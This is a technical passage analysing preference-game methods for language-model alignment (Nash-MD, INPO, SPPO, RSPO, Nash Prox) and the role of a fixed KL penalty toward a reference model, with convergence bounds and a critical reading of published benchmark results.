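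Updating against the mixture instead of $\pi_t$ matters most when steps are large. In the same cycle with a uniform reference model, the equilibrium is also uniform. Near the equilibrium, one update against $\pi_t$ multiplies the policy's squared distance from it, measured in log-probabilities, by $\lambda^2 + \gamma^2/108$. The mixture is closer to the equilibrium than $\pi_t$ is, so updating against it moves the policy less around the equilibrium, and the factor becomes $\lambda^2(1 + \gamma^2/108)$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 10$, the squared distance grows by 18% per update against $\pi_t$ but falls by about half against the mixture. With $\gamma = 1$, it falls by about 9% either way.

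Self-play, in which the policy plays against its current self, can reach the regularized game's equilibrium in the last iterate without Nash-MD's mixture opponent. Munos and colleagues did not expect this, even with exact updates, but Sokota and colleagues' theorem for MMD covers this kind of game when the payoffs are exact and the step is small enough. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) extends last-iterate convergence to self-play with policy gradients, which adjust a model's parameters from sampled responses, provided that $\beta$ is large enough and the model satisfies several regularity assumptions.

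### The convergence theorem

Theorem 1 of Munos and colleagues concerns exact updates with a shrinking step. With $\gamma_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$, the policy after $T$ updates satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

The proof bounds the error of each update from the error of the last. Because the center is a geometric mixture,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \Vert m_t) \le \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \Vert \pi_t) + \beta\gamma\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(m_t \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

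A standard inequality for mirror descent then bounds the result of moving from $m_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \Vert \pi_{t+1}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \Vert m_t) + \gamma\Big[\frac12 - P(\pi^* \succ m_t)\Big] + 2\gamma^2.$$

The $\frac12$ is the mixture's win rate against itself. When we put the first inequality into the second, the two brackets combine into $\gamma\big[\frac12 - P_\beta(\pi^* \succ m_t)\big]$. This cannot be positive, because the equilibrium policy never loses the regularized game. What remains is

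$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \Vert \pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\beta\gamma)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \Vert \pi_t) + 2\gamma^2.$$

The brackets combine only because the same mixture $m_t$ is both the proximal center and the opponent. If the opponent were $\pi_t$, the game would contain the penalty on $\pi_t$, but the inequality for the center would still contain the penalty on $m_t$.

With the shrinking step, $\beta\gamma$ is 1 at $t = 0$, so the mixture is the reference model alone and the first update discards the starting policy. The density-ratio limit of $e^{1/\beta}$ therefore applies from the first update, even if training begins from a checkpoint far from the reference model.

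However, the bound is a weak guarantee of progress. By the variance argument used earlier, the equilibrium's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $1/(8\beta^2)$. If training starts at the reference model, the theorem's bound takes 63 updates to fall to that value. For $\beta$ below 1/4, the limit of $1/(2\beta)$ is tighter, and the theorem's bound takes about $16/\beta$ updates to reach it. That is about 2,000 updates at $\beta = 0.008$, the value used in the language-model experiment below.

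Most of this delay comes from a loose constant. Since win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, we can use the same variance argument to replace $2\gamma^2$ with $\gamma^2/8$. The final bound becomes $1/(2\beta^2(T+1))$, which is sixteen times smaller. It falls to $1/(8\beta^2)$ after three updates and, at $\beta = 0.008$, to $1/(2\beta)$ after about 125.

With the better constant, Nash-MD can have a stronger guarantee than MMD early in training. If we subtract 0.5 from the win probabilities, MMD's largest allowed step is $\eta = 4\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, its error bound halves about every 1,700 updates. Starting from the limit of 50 nats, MMD's bound after 1,000 updates is about 34 nats, compared with 5 for Nash-MD. After 20,000 updates, MMD's bound is smaller, at about 0.02 nats compared with 0.25 for Nash-MD.

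### What happens with a constant step

If $\gamma$ stays constant, repeating the inequality for one update gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \Vert \pi_t) \le (1-\beta\gamma)^t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \Vert \pi_0) + \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}.$$

With more updates, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving only the second. A smaller step size reduces the second term but makes the first shrink more slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.001$, the second term is 0.02 nats, but the first takes about 6,900 updates to halve.

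Part of the remaining error is real. Setting $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t = \pi$ in the update and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y \succ m)/\beta}, \qquad m \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\omega}\,\pi^{1-\omega},$$

where $\omega = \beta\gamma$ is the mixture's weight on the reference model. The policy is the best penalized reply to a mixture of itself and the reference model. At the equilibrium, it would be the best reply to itself.

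Putting the formula for $\pi$ into the formula for the mixture $m$ gives $m(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(1-\omega)P(y \succ m)/\beta}$, so $m$ is the exact equilibrium of a game with the larger penalty weight $\beta/(1-\omega)$. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, prove this for the related method described below. A developer could therefore obtain an exact equilibrium by deploying the mixture, but would have to run two models.

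The table shows these fixed points for the cycle with reference probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and $\beta = 0.05$. The last column gives the most a rival could gain over an even result in the regularized game.

| Weight on the reference model, $\omega$ | Policy's probabilities of A, B, C | Rival's largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the equilibrium) | 0.449, 0.132, 0.419 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.420, 0.110, 0.470 | 0.001 |
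| 0.5 | 0.347, 0.031, 0.622 | 0.019 |
| 1 (best reply to the reference model) | 0.435, 0.005, 0.560 | 0.016 |

As $\omega$ rises, the policy gives C too often, because the reference model often gives A, which makes C look better than it is against an opponent that has adapted. B almost disappears, even though it beats C. At $\omega = 0.125$, the policy is only 0.006 nats from the equilibrium, while the floor in the theorem is 100 nats.

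If $\beta$ is small enough, the policy may not converge with a constant step size. In the cycle with a uniform reference model, for example, the policy spirals outward when $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 50$, even though it plays against the mixture.

### Nash-MD-PG, the version for language models

A language model cannot update the probability of every possible response separately, so Munos and colleagues approximate Nash-MD with a policy-gradient method, Nash-MD-PG. For each prompt, the trainer samples $y$ from the current policy and $y'$ from the mixture and asks the preference model which is better. It then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

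$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\Big[P(y \succ y') - \frac12 - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

This differs from Nash-MD in that the mixture weight $\omega$ is a separate setting that stays constant, and $\beta$ can vary independently of it. (Munos and colleagues call the mixture weight $\beta$, but here $\beta$ always means the penalty weight.) In the theorem's schedule, $\omega$ starts at 1 and falls as $2/(t+2)$, so it reaches 0.125 after 14 updates and about 0.0002 after 10,000. Munos and colleagues suggest trying a falling weight in future work.

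The KL penalty now measures divergence from the reference model alone. Each update starts with the policy at the proximal center, where the proximal term has zero gradient, so the fixed penalty affects the direction of a single gradient step but the proximal term doesn't. A closer copy of Nash-MD would freeze the mixture and take several gradient steps before replacing it. Here, only the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the policy moves, so the method has a fixed target but no explicit proximal term.

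Nash-MD-PG also changes how the two models are mixed. Sampling from the mixture of whole responses would require a normalizing constant summed over every possible response, so Nash-MD-PG mixes the models' log-probabilities for the next token, rescales them, samples a token and repeats.

Mixing token by token gives a different distribution from mixing whole responses. Suppose both models choose X or Y as the first token with equal probability. After X, they give the same probabilities for the second token. After Y, one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other reverses them. With $\omega = 0.5$, mixing whole responses starts with X 62.5% of the time, because a geometric mixture favors responses that have high probability under both models. Mixing token by token starts with X 50% of the time, because the first token's probability doesn't depend on later disagreement.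 Munos and colleagues leave analyzing this difference to future work, and the difference could accumulate over a long response.

If a policy can represent any distribution over responses and the gradient is zero, the bracketed term in the update must have the same average for every $y$. Nash-MD-PG then has the fixed point derived above for a constant step, $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y \succ m)/\beta}$, with its own value of $\omega$. This is generally not the regularized equilibrium. The density-ratio bound of $e^{1/\beta}$ still holds, because $P(y \succ m)$ lies between 0 and 1 for any opponent $m$. Token-level mixing changes $m$, so the mixture is no longer an exact equilibrium at $\beta/(1-\omega)$, but the bound still holds.

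For a developer who cares mainly about staying near a tested model, the worst case is therefore no worse if training ends at this fixed point instead of the equilibrium. At $\beta = 0.008$, however, the limit is $e^{125}$, or about $10^{54}$, which is too large to rule out much.

### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD-PG on text summarization. The policy had 770 million parameters and started from a supervised model that also served as the reference model. They trained it using a preference model with 3 billion parameters, which had been trained on about 93,000 human comparisons. Every Nash-MD-PG run lasted 10,000 steps with $\beta = 0.008$. For comparison, they trained an RLHF policy using a reward model of the same size.

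PaLM 2 Large, a larger language model, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each entry below. The sampling error is at most 2.3 percentage points.

| Weight on the reference model, $\omega$ | Wins against the reference model (%) | Wins against RLHF (%) | Wins against self-play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| 0.25 | 98.9 | 51.9 | 50.4 |
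| 0.375 | 98.7 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.625 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| 0.75 | 96.5 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| 1 (reference model only) | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 |

The best results came at mixture weights from 0.125 to 0.375, with 0.125 the best overall. Munos and colleagues conclude that playing against a mixture works better than playing against either model alone. The evidence against large weights is strong, but the evidence for an advantage over self-play is weaker. At 0.25, the win rate against self-play is indistinguishable from 50%, and the dip between 0.125 and 0.375 suggests that chance differences between training runs matter, which the sampling error does not include.

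The result at $\omega = 1$ is odd because that policy trained only to beat the reference model, yet beat it less often than any other policy in the table. The policy may not have finished optimizing its own objective, since an opponent that nearly always loses gives it little information about which of its winning summaries are better. Munos and colleagues suggest instead that it exploited flaws in the preference model, but this seems less likely. If it had, the preference model used in training should have rated it highly, but under the regularized preferences from that model it also had the lowest score against the reference model, 93.3%, compared with 98.1% for self-play. A small $\omega$ may therefore help as much by speeding up learning as by improving the end point.

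"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" qualifies its comparison with RLHF because the two approaches use different learned models. The preference model was slightly more accurate on test comparisons, at about 78% against 76%. The paper presents the experiment as a demonstration of how the method could work in practice, not as evidence that it is superior. It also uses the same settings for all the preference-based methods instead of tuning each one.

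### Online IPO and IPO-MD

Calandriello and colleagues did tune each method, on the same task, and the mixture showed no clear advantage. They began with identity policy optimisation (IPO), which trains directly on pairs of responses. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, its loss is

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

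The loss targets a fixed gap between the two log-ratios, so widening the gap without limit brings no benefit. The original method uses a fixed dataset, but in online IPO the current policy generates both responses and a preference model compares them. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the expected update then points in the same direction as the self-play update in the regularized game, so the only fixed point is the equilibrium $\pi^*$.

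IPO-MD uses the same loss but draws both responses from the mixture. It has the same fixed point as Nash-MD-PG with the same $\beta$ and $\omega$. Away from that point, the two methods' updates differ because Nash-MD-PG averages over responses from the current policy rather than the mixture. IPO-MD also learns from both responses in each pair, which can make the gradient less noisy.

They selected the best checkpoint for each method from runs of up to 30,000 steps, repeated the best setting with three random seeds, and used PaLM 2 as the judge.

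| Method | Wins against IPO-MD (%) | Wins against Nash-MD-PG (%) | Wins against RL on a reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 51.5 | 62.1 | 79.1 |
| IPO-MD | 50.0 | 60.8 | 77.8 |
| Nash-MD-PG | 39.2 | 50.0 | 72.9 |

Online IPO and IPO-MD were statistically indistinguishable. Online IPO is self-play and IPO-MD adds the mixture, so comparing them isolates the effect of the mixture better than the comparison with Nash-MD-PG does. The result does not reproduce the 59% win rate over self-play that Munos and colleagues found at $\omega = 0.125$. They attribute some of the difference between the papers to tuning.

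The large gap between the IPO methods and Nash-MD-PG is harder to interpret. Calandriello and colleagues conclude that the IPO methods are more robust and closer to a Nash optimum, but the best settings they list are $\beta = 1$ for both IPO methods and $\beta = 0.008$ for Nash-MD-PG. These values define very different games, and a higher win rate against a few opponents doesn't measure distance from either game's equilibrium.

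The density-ratio bound also raises doubts about whether the IPO policies reached their fixed points. At $\beta = 1$, the fixed-point policy could make no response more than $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as the reference model does, so its win rate against any opponent could be at most about 2.7 times the reference model's. In Munos and colleagues' experiment, the reference model beat the RLHF baseline 1% of the time. If the baseline here was about as strong, online IPO at its fixed point could have beaten it at most 2.7% of the time, but it won 79%. Either the trained policy was far from the fixed point or the code scaled the penalty differently from the formula, for example by averaging log-probabilities over tokens instead of adding them. In either case, a developer could not have used the stated $\beta$ to work out how far the trained model might move from the reference model.

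## What do later preference-game methods show about the fixed term?

Experiments with later methods moderately support the fixed term. Five published comparisons added the usual KL penalty toward the reference model to training that was otherwise regularized only toward the previous policy. The final benchmark score rose in all five, but none reports retuning the run without the penalty, and the largest gains are hard to attribute to the fixed target itself. The theoretical support is clearer because several convergence and learning results depend on the fixed term.

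### INPO: learning from pairs instead of win rates

INPO applies the two-penalty update to a preference game, with the current policy as its own opponent. With $m_t$ for the geometric mixture and $\gamma$ for the inverse of the total penalty weight, as for Nash-MD, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto m_t(y)\,e^{\gamma P(y \succ \pi_t)}.$$

This is magnetic mirror descent with win rates as payoffs. The difficulty is $P(y \succ \pi_t)$, the chance that $y$ beats a response from the current policy, because estimating it takes many comparisons for every response. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* avoids the estimate by looking at two responses at a time. The normalizing constants then cancel, and the exact update satisfies

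$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{m_t(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y')}{m_t(y')} = \gamma\big[P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)\big].$$

The trainer samples two responses from $\pi_t$, asks which is better, and minimizes

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{m_t(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{m_t(y^-)} - \frac{\gamma}{2}\Big)^2,$$

where $y^+$ won and $y^-$ lost. This is the IPO loss with the mixture in place of the reference model. It needs log-probabilities from the reference model and the current policy, but no samples from the mixture.

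A case with two responses shows why the constant $\gamma/2$ works. Suppose A beats B with probability $p$. The target for the fitted gap between A and B is $\gamma/2$ when A wins and $-\gamma/2$ when B wins. The best fit is the average target, $\gamma(p - \frac12)$, which is the gap the update requires. With more responses, each is compared with random responses from $\pi_t$, so its wins and losses average to its win rate.

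The argument holds only if both responses are random draws from $\pi_t$. In the experiments, the trainer instead sampled eight responses per prompt, ran a tournament, and trained on the best and the worst. The tournament takes 11 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 28. But selected pairs tend to have more one-sided outcomes than random pairs, so minimizing the loss probably changes the policy more than the exact update would.

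### What INPO's proofs assume

Nash-MD's proof relies on using the same mixture policy as both the proximal center and the opponent. INPO's proof replaces the fixed penalty with its linear approximation at $\pi_t$, so the center, the opponent and the penalty all refer to $\pi_t$. This approximation contains $\log(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the proof has to assume that the absolute value of this log-ratio is at most some constant $B$.

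If the updates are exact and start at the reference model, the fixed term ensures that the assumption holds with $B = 1/\beta$, by the same argument as the density-ratio bound. Without the fixed term, the log-ratios could reach $\gamma t$ after $t$ updates, so no single constant would bound them for all run lengths.

The paper proves two results. One bounds regret, the total amount by which the policies did worse than the equilibrium policy would have done in the same rounds. It grows as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ updates, so the average of all the policies approaches the regularized equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. The other gives last-iterate convergence under Nash-MD's schedule of shrinking steps. With $B = 1/\beta$, the bound is

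$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \pi_T) \le \frac{32}{\beta^2(T+1)},$$

four times the bound for Nash-MD.

We can infer little about the experiments from either result. The experiments used a constant total penalty weight of 0.005, with a third of it on the reference model, so $\beta$ was about 0.0017. After three updates, the last-iterate bound would be about 2.9 million nats even under the shrinking schedule, although the equilibrium is at most 300 nats from the reference model. The density-ratio limit is $e^{600}$, which is too large to be useful in practice.

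### INPO with and without the fixed term

The main experiment started from a supervised fine-tuned version of LLaMA-3-8B and ran three iterations, each with new prompts. Existing models supplied the preferences. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 questions with its own answers, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems, and MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10.

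| Method | Source of preferences | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO, no fixed term | Preference model | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |
| INPO, no fixed term | Reward model | 35.4 | 33.6 | 8.10 |
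| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |

Iterative DPO repeatedly fits a policy to fresh comparisons, on the assumption that preferences follow a reward. SPPO, described below, has no fixed term.

INPO scored higher with the fixed term on all three benchmarks and with both sources of preferences. The differences are small, at 1.0 and 2.2 points on AlpacaEval. If every question were a simple win or loss, the sampling error on a single score would be about 1.7 points, though comparing two models on the same questions reduces the error in the difference. The six wins come from only two pairs of runs, so they are weaker evidence than six independent wins would be.

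The test also left little room for the fixed term to affect the results. In the first iteration, the current policy is the reference model, so the mixture and the loss are the same with or without the fixed term. Only the second and third iterations differ. If win rates stayed constant and the updates were exact, the multiplier on the win rate would go from 200 to 333 to 422 with the fixed term, and from 200 to 400 to 600 without it. A run without the fixed term could reach 422 by taking smaller steps. The paper describes setting $\beta$ to zero but doesn't mention searching again for the best step size.

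INPO without the fixed term still beat SPPO by 8.8 points on AlpacaEval, although both methods target chained updates. Most of INPO's lead over SPPO must therefore come from other parts of the method, such as the pair loss or the choice of the best and worst responses. On six academic benchmarks, SPPO averaged 59.5, close to INPO's 60.0, and both improved on the starting model's 55.5, although the INPO paper credits KL regularization with preventing a loss of ability on these benchmarks.

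### SPPO and RSPO

Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) makes chained updates in which the reward of a response is its win rate against the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}.$$

The trainer estimates each win rate by comparing several responses to the same prompt, then minimizes the squared difference between $\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ and $\eta(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \frac12)$. The $\frac12$ replaces the normalizing constant.

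Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) say in *RSPO* that SPPO converges to the Nash equilibrium of the game without penalties. With exact updates, the average policy does converge to it, and INPO's regret argument with $\beta = 0$ gives a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, but the current policy may not converge because chained updates can spiral away from the equilibrium.

RSPO adds a penalty toward the reference model to SPPO's loss and changes nothing else. Write $w$ for its weight. In practice, Tang and colleagues estimate the usual KL penalty by the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2$ over sampled responses, so the loss for one response is

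$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\big(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big)\Big)^2 + w\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{1}{1+w}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \eta\big(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

Apart from normalization, this is the two-penalty update with $\lambda = 1/(1+w)$ and $\beta = w/\eta$. At $w = 0.5$, the most common setting, the reference model gets a third of the total weight, the same share as in INPO.

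Their convergence proof applies Sokota and colleagues' theorem to other penalties that are strongly convex relative to the negative entropy. They note that the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi)$, fails this condition but meets it when some of the usual, or reverse, KL divergence is added. The chi-squared divergence, which averages squared probability ratios, also fails the condition, although they say it meets it. With two equally likely responses under the reference model, the chi-squared divergence has constant curvature, while the curvature of the negative entropy grows without limit as either probability approaches zero. The proof therefore does not cover their chi-squared runs.

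### RSPO's results

The experiments used three instruction-tuned models and a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. Each of the three iterations used a different third of about 60,000 prompts, with five responses per prompt. Self-BLEU measures overlap among 16 responses to the same prompt, so a lower value means more variety. A dash marks a value missing from the published tables.

| Model | Fixed penalty and its weight | AlpacaEval after iterations 1, 2, 3 (%) | Final length | Final self-BLEU |
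|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None (SPPO) | 24.8, 26.9, 28.5 | 2,163 | 0.758 |
| Mistral-7B | Reverse KL, 0.5 | 25.5, 32.3, 34.2 | – | 0.691 |
| Mistral-7B | Reverse KL, 0.5, and forward KL, 0.1 | 23.2, 27.9, 35.4 | 2,286 | 0.714 |
| Mistral-7B | Chi-squared, 0.1 | 26.7, 28.8, 30.0 | – | 0.739 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | None (SPPO) | 31.7, 35.2, 38.8 | 2,066 | – |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Reverse KL, 0.5 | 31.0, 35.9, 43.7 | 2,504 | – |
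| LLaMA-3-8B | Forward KL, 0.1 | 26.7, 32.2, 36.6 | 1,948 | – |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Reverse and forward KL | 30.9, 34.9, 41.8 | 2,465 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | None (SPPO) | 43.7, 49.2, 50.5 | 2,471 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | Reverse KL, 0.1 | 41.9, 48.9, 51.8 | 2,443 | – |

Reverse KL raised the final length-controlled score on every model, by 5.7 points on Mistral, 4.9 on LLaMA and 1.3 on Gemma. On Mistral, the combined penalty also raised the win rate without length control from 31.0% to 38.3%. Forward KL alone shortened LLaMA's responses but lowered its score. On Mistral, all three fixed penalties tested for variety increased it, and reverse KL increased it the most.

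Other measures of quality changed less. ArmoRM, a separate reward model, gave Mistral an overall score of 0.719 when trained with the combined penalty and 0.716 when trained with SPPO. SPPO scored slightly higher on honesty and helpfulness.

Tang and colleagues also extended SPPO on Mistral to nine iterations. Its score peaked at 29.2% after the third, fell to 22.9% after the eighth and ended at 24.5%, while the average length grew from 1,802 to 3,402. They attribute the decline to over-optimization and report that reverse KL reduced it. One would expect this from chained updates, which have no fixed end point. But the prompts were split into thirds, so runs longer than three iterations reused them, and overfitting may have contributed.

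### Does the gain come from the fixed target?

RSPO is the most direct test of adding a fixed penalty to an existing method. INPO's comparison is better controlled in one respect, because it keeps the total penalty weight constant and moves a third of it from the previous policy to the reference model. In RSPO, a fixed penalty with $w = 0.5$ raises the total weight by half. In the first iteration, where the previous policy is the reference model, the added penalty has the same effect on the exact update as making SPPO's step a third smaller. A fair comparison would include SPPO with smaller steps, but Tang and colleagues kept SPPO's default settings while choosing the type and weight of the fixed penalty separately for each model.

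Smaller steps alone would not explain the result on Mistral, though. If win rates stayed constant, exact updates with and without the fixed term would follow the same path. After three iterations, SPPO's multiplier would be $3\eta$ and RSPO's about $1.4\eta$, between SPPO's values after one and two iterations. SPPO scored 24.8% after one iteration and 26.9% after two, while RSPO with reverse KL scored 34.2% after three. No SPPO checkpoint in nine iterations scored above 29.2%. Either the changing win rates had a large effect or, more likely, the fixed term changed how well the network optimized its objective.

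Tang and colleagues suggest that the reference model compensates for errors in the preference model, but the fixed term also seems to improve optimization. If it only compensated for errors, RSPO should do better than SPPO with outside judges but worse with the preference model used in training, which SPPO optimizes for without a fixed term. Yet RSPO's final Mistral policy beat SPPO's in 57% of comparisons judged by that model. Each SPPO update relies on noisy win rates from five responses, and errors from earlier updates carry forward at full strength, while the fixed term makes them fade.

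Variation between runs is another concern. On Mistral, adding a forward penalty with a weight of 0.01 to the reverse penalty lowered the final score from 34.2% to 32.2%, while a weight of 0.1 raised it to 35.4%. The smaller weight should have had almost no effect, so scores probably vary by about two points by chance. Gemma's gain of 1.3 points is within that range, but the gains on Mistral and LLaMA are well outside it.

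Neither paper's results include the KL divergence of the trained policies from the reference model. On LLaMA, training with the reverse KL penalty led to longer responses than SPPO (an average of 2,504 against 2,066), so a policy trained with the fixed penalty isn't necessarily closer to the reference model in every respect. These experiments make a reasonable case for trying a fixed penalty to improve benchmark scores, but they give no evidence on whether what a developer learned by testing the reference model still holds after training.

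### The proximal-point method

The proximal-point method of Tiapkin and colleagues solves a whole game in each outer update instead of taking one step. Given the policy $\pi_k$, the next policy is the equilibrium of

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \; P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_k) + \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\Vert\, \pi_k).$$

The reference model inside $P_\beta$ stays fixed throughout training. The proximal center $\pi_k$ stays fixed while the players solve each inner game, and the solution then replaces it. By contrast, methods that move the magnet after each game give up the original reference model.

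The exact solution satisfies

$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_k(y)^{\lambda}\,e^{\eta\lambda P(y \succ \pi_{k+1})}.$$

The opponent is now the new policy, whereas INPO uses $\pi_t$ and Nash-MD uses the mixture. Because $\pi_{k+1}$ appears on both sides of the update equation, finding it requires an inner training loop, but the players no longer respond to outdated opponents. If we compare $\pi_{k+1}$ with the equilibrium $\pi^*$, the win-rate terms cancel as they did in the proof that the equilibrium is unique. Each exact outer update therefore reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \Vert \pi_k)$ by at least a factor of $\lambda$, for any $\eta$. The density-ratio limit of $e^{1/\beta}$ holds, as it does for Nash-MD.

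Tiapkin and colleagues prove a slightly slower rate that allows for errors in the inner games:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \pi_k) \le \Big(1 + \frac{\beta\eta}{2}\Big)^{-k}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \pi_0) + \frac{2\epsilon}{\beta^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the average squared size of the gradient left over in each inner game. At $\beta = 0.01$, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.0000005 to keep the last term below 0.01 nats.

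With $\beta = 0.01$, $\beta\eta = 0.1$, exact inner solutions and a starting divergence of 50 nats, the proximal-point method's bound falls to about 0.4 nats after 100 outer updates. Nash-MD's bound, with the sharper constant, takes about 13,000 updates to reach that level. The proximal-point method therefore has the better guarantee here only if solving an inner game takes less computation than about 130 Nash-MD updates.

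Another advantage for neural networks is that $\beta$ can be small. The convergence proof for plain self-play with policy gradients requires a large $\beta$, but here the inner games have a total penalty weight of $\beta + 1/\eta$, which can be large even when $\beta$ is small. In the simplest setting, without prompts, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ gradient updates and $1/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors.

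The practical version, Nash Prox, does not solve each inner game to completion. Its proximal center is a slowly updated average of the network's past parameters, which the theorem does not cover. On synthetic preference games, averaged over 25 random seeds, Nash Prox ended closer to the regularized equilibrium than Nash-MD and the other methods tested. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language-model experiment because sampling from its mixture was too slow. They estimated that it would take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

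In that experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with Nash Prox beat one trained with online IPO in 56.3% of comparisons (±1.7 points). Both methods have a fixed target and differ mainly in the proximal term that Nash Prox adds, so the result supports adding that term but does not test the fixed term.

### Exploration and learning from fixed data

Two theoretical papers from 2026 show that the fixed term affects how much data a learner needs. To prove that INPO's inefficiency can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$, Nan and colleagues construct a game in which, with batches of $n$ samples, it makes no useful progress in $T$ rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever

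$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\,e^{1/(4\beta)}.$$

At $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this covers any run of up to about 900 million samples, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the result is too weak to matter.

ENPO keeps both the reference model and the previous policy in its loss. It also trains an explorer policy to find opponents that expose poorly understood parts of the game, and collects comparisons with that policy's responses. This removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. Another version, BENPO, limits total regret to the order of $\log T$, but it needs more powerful subroutines that may be impractical for language models.

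Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, study a learner that has only a fixed set of $n$ comparisons. It estimates the payoffs by least squares and solves the regularized game for those estimates. Earlier work assigned low payoffs to responses that the data covered poorly, and proved an error bound of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of order $1/n$ without this precaution, so a hundred times more data reduces the bound by a factor of about 100 instead of 10.

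The faster rate comes from the fixed term. Against a given opponent, a player's best policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times the exponential of the payoff divided by $\beta$. If every estimated payoff is within $\delta$ of the truth, the exponents are off by at most $\delta/\beta$, and the KL divergence between the estimated and true best policies is at most $\delta^2/(2\beta^2)$. The loss in the objective is $\beta$ times that divergence:

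$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\delta^2}{2\beta}.$$

Statistical errors usually shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so their squares shrink as $1/n$. Without the fixed term, a small error $\delta$ could switch the best policy from one response to another, and the loss could be proportional to $\delta$ rather than $\delta^2$. The full proof also requires showing that the equilibrium is stable when both players use estimated payoffs.

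The data must still cover every pair of policies in which at least one player uses its equilibrium policy, not just the equilibrium pair. A small $\beta$ also weakens the bound. Zhang and colleagues prove that when self-play replaces the exact solution, the last policy has the same statistical error plus an optimization error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

### How the methods compare

The rates below assume exact updates unless the table mentions data or errors. One outer update of the proximal-point method can require far more computation than one update of the other methods.

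| Method | Fixed target? | Proximal center | Converges to | Proven rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | Yes | Current policy | Regularized equilibrium | Factor $1/(1+\beta\eta)$ per update, small steps |
| Nash-MD | Yes | Mixture of current policy and reference model | Regularized equilibrium | $1/T$, shrinking steps |
| INPO | Yes | Current policy | Regularized equilibrium | $1/T$ for the last policy, $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the average |
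| SPPO | No | Current policy | Equilibrium without penalties, for the average policy | $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
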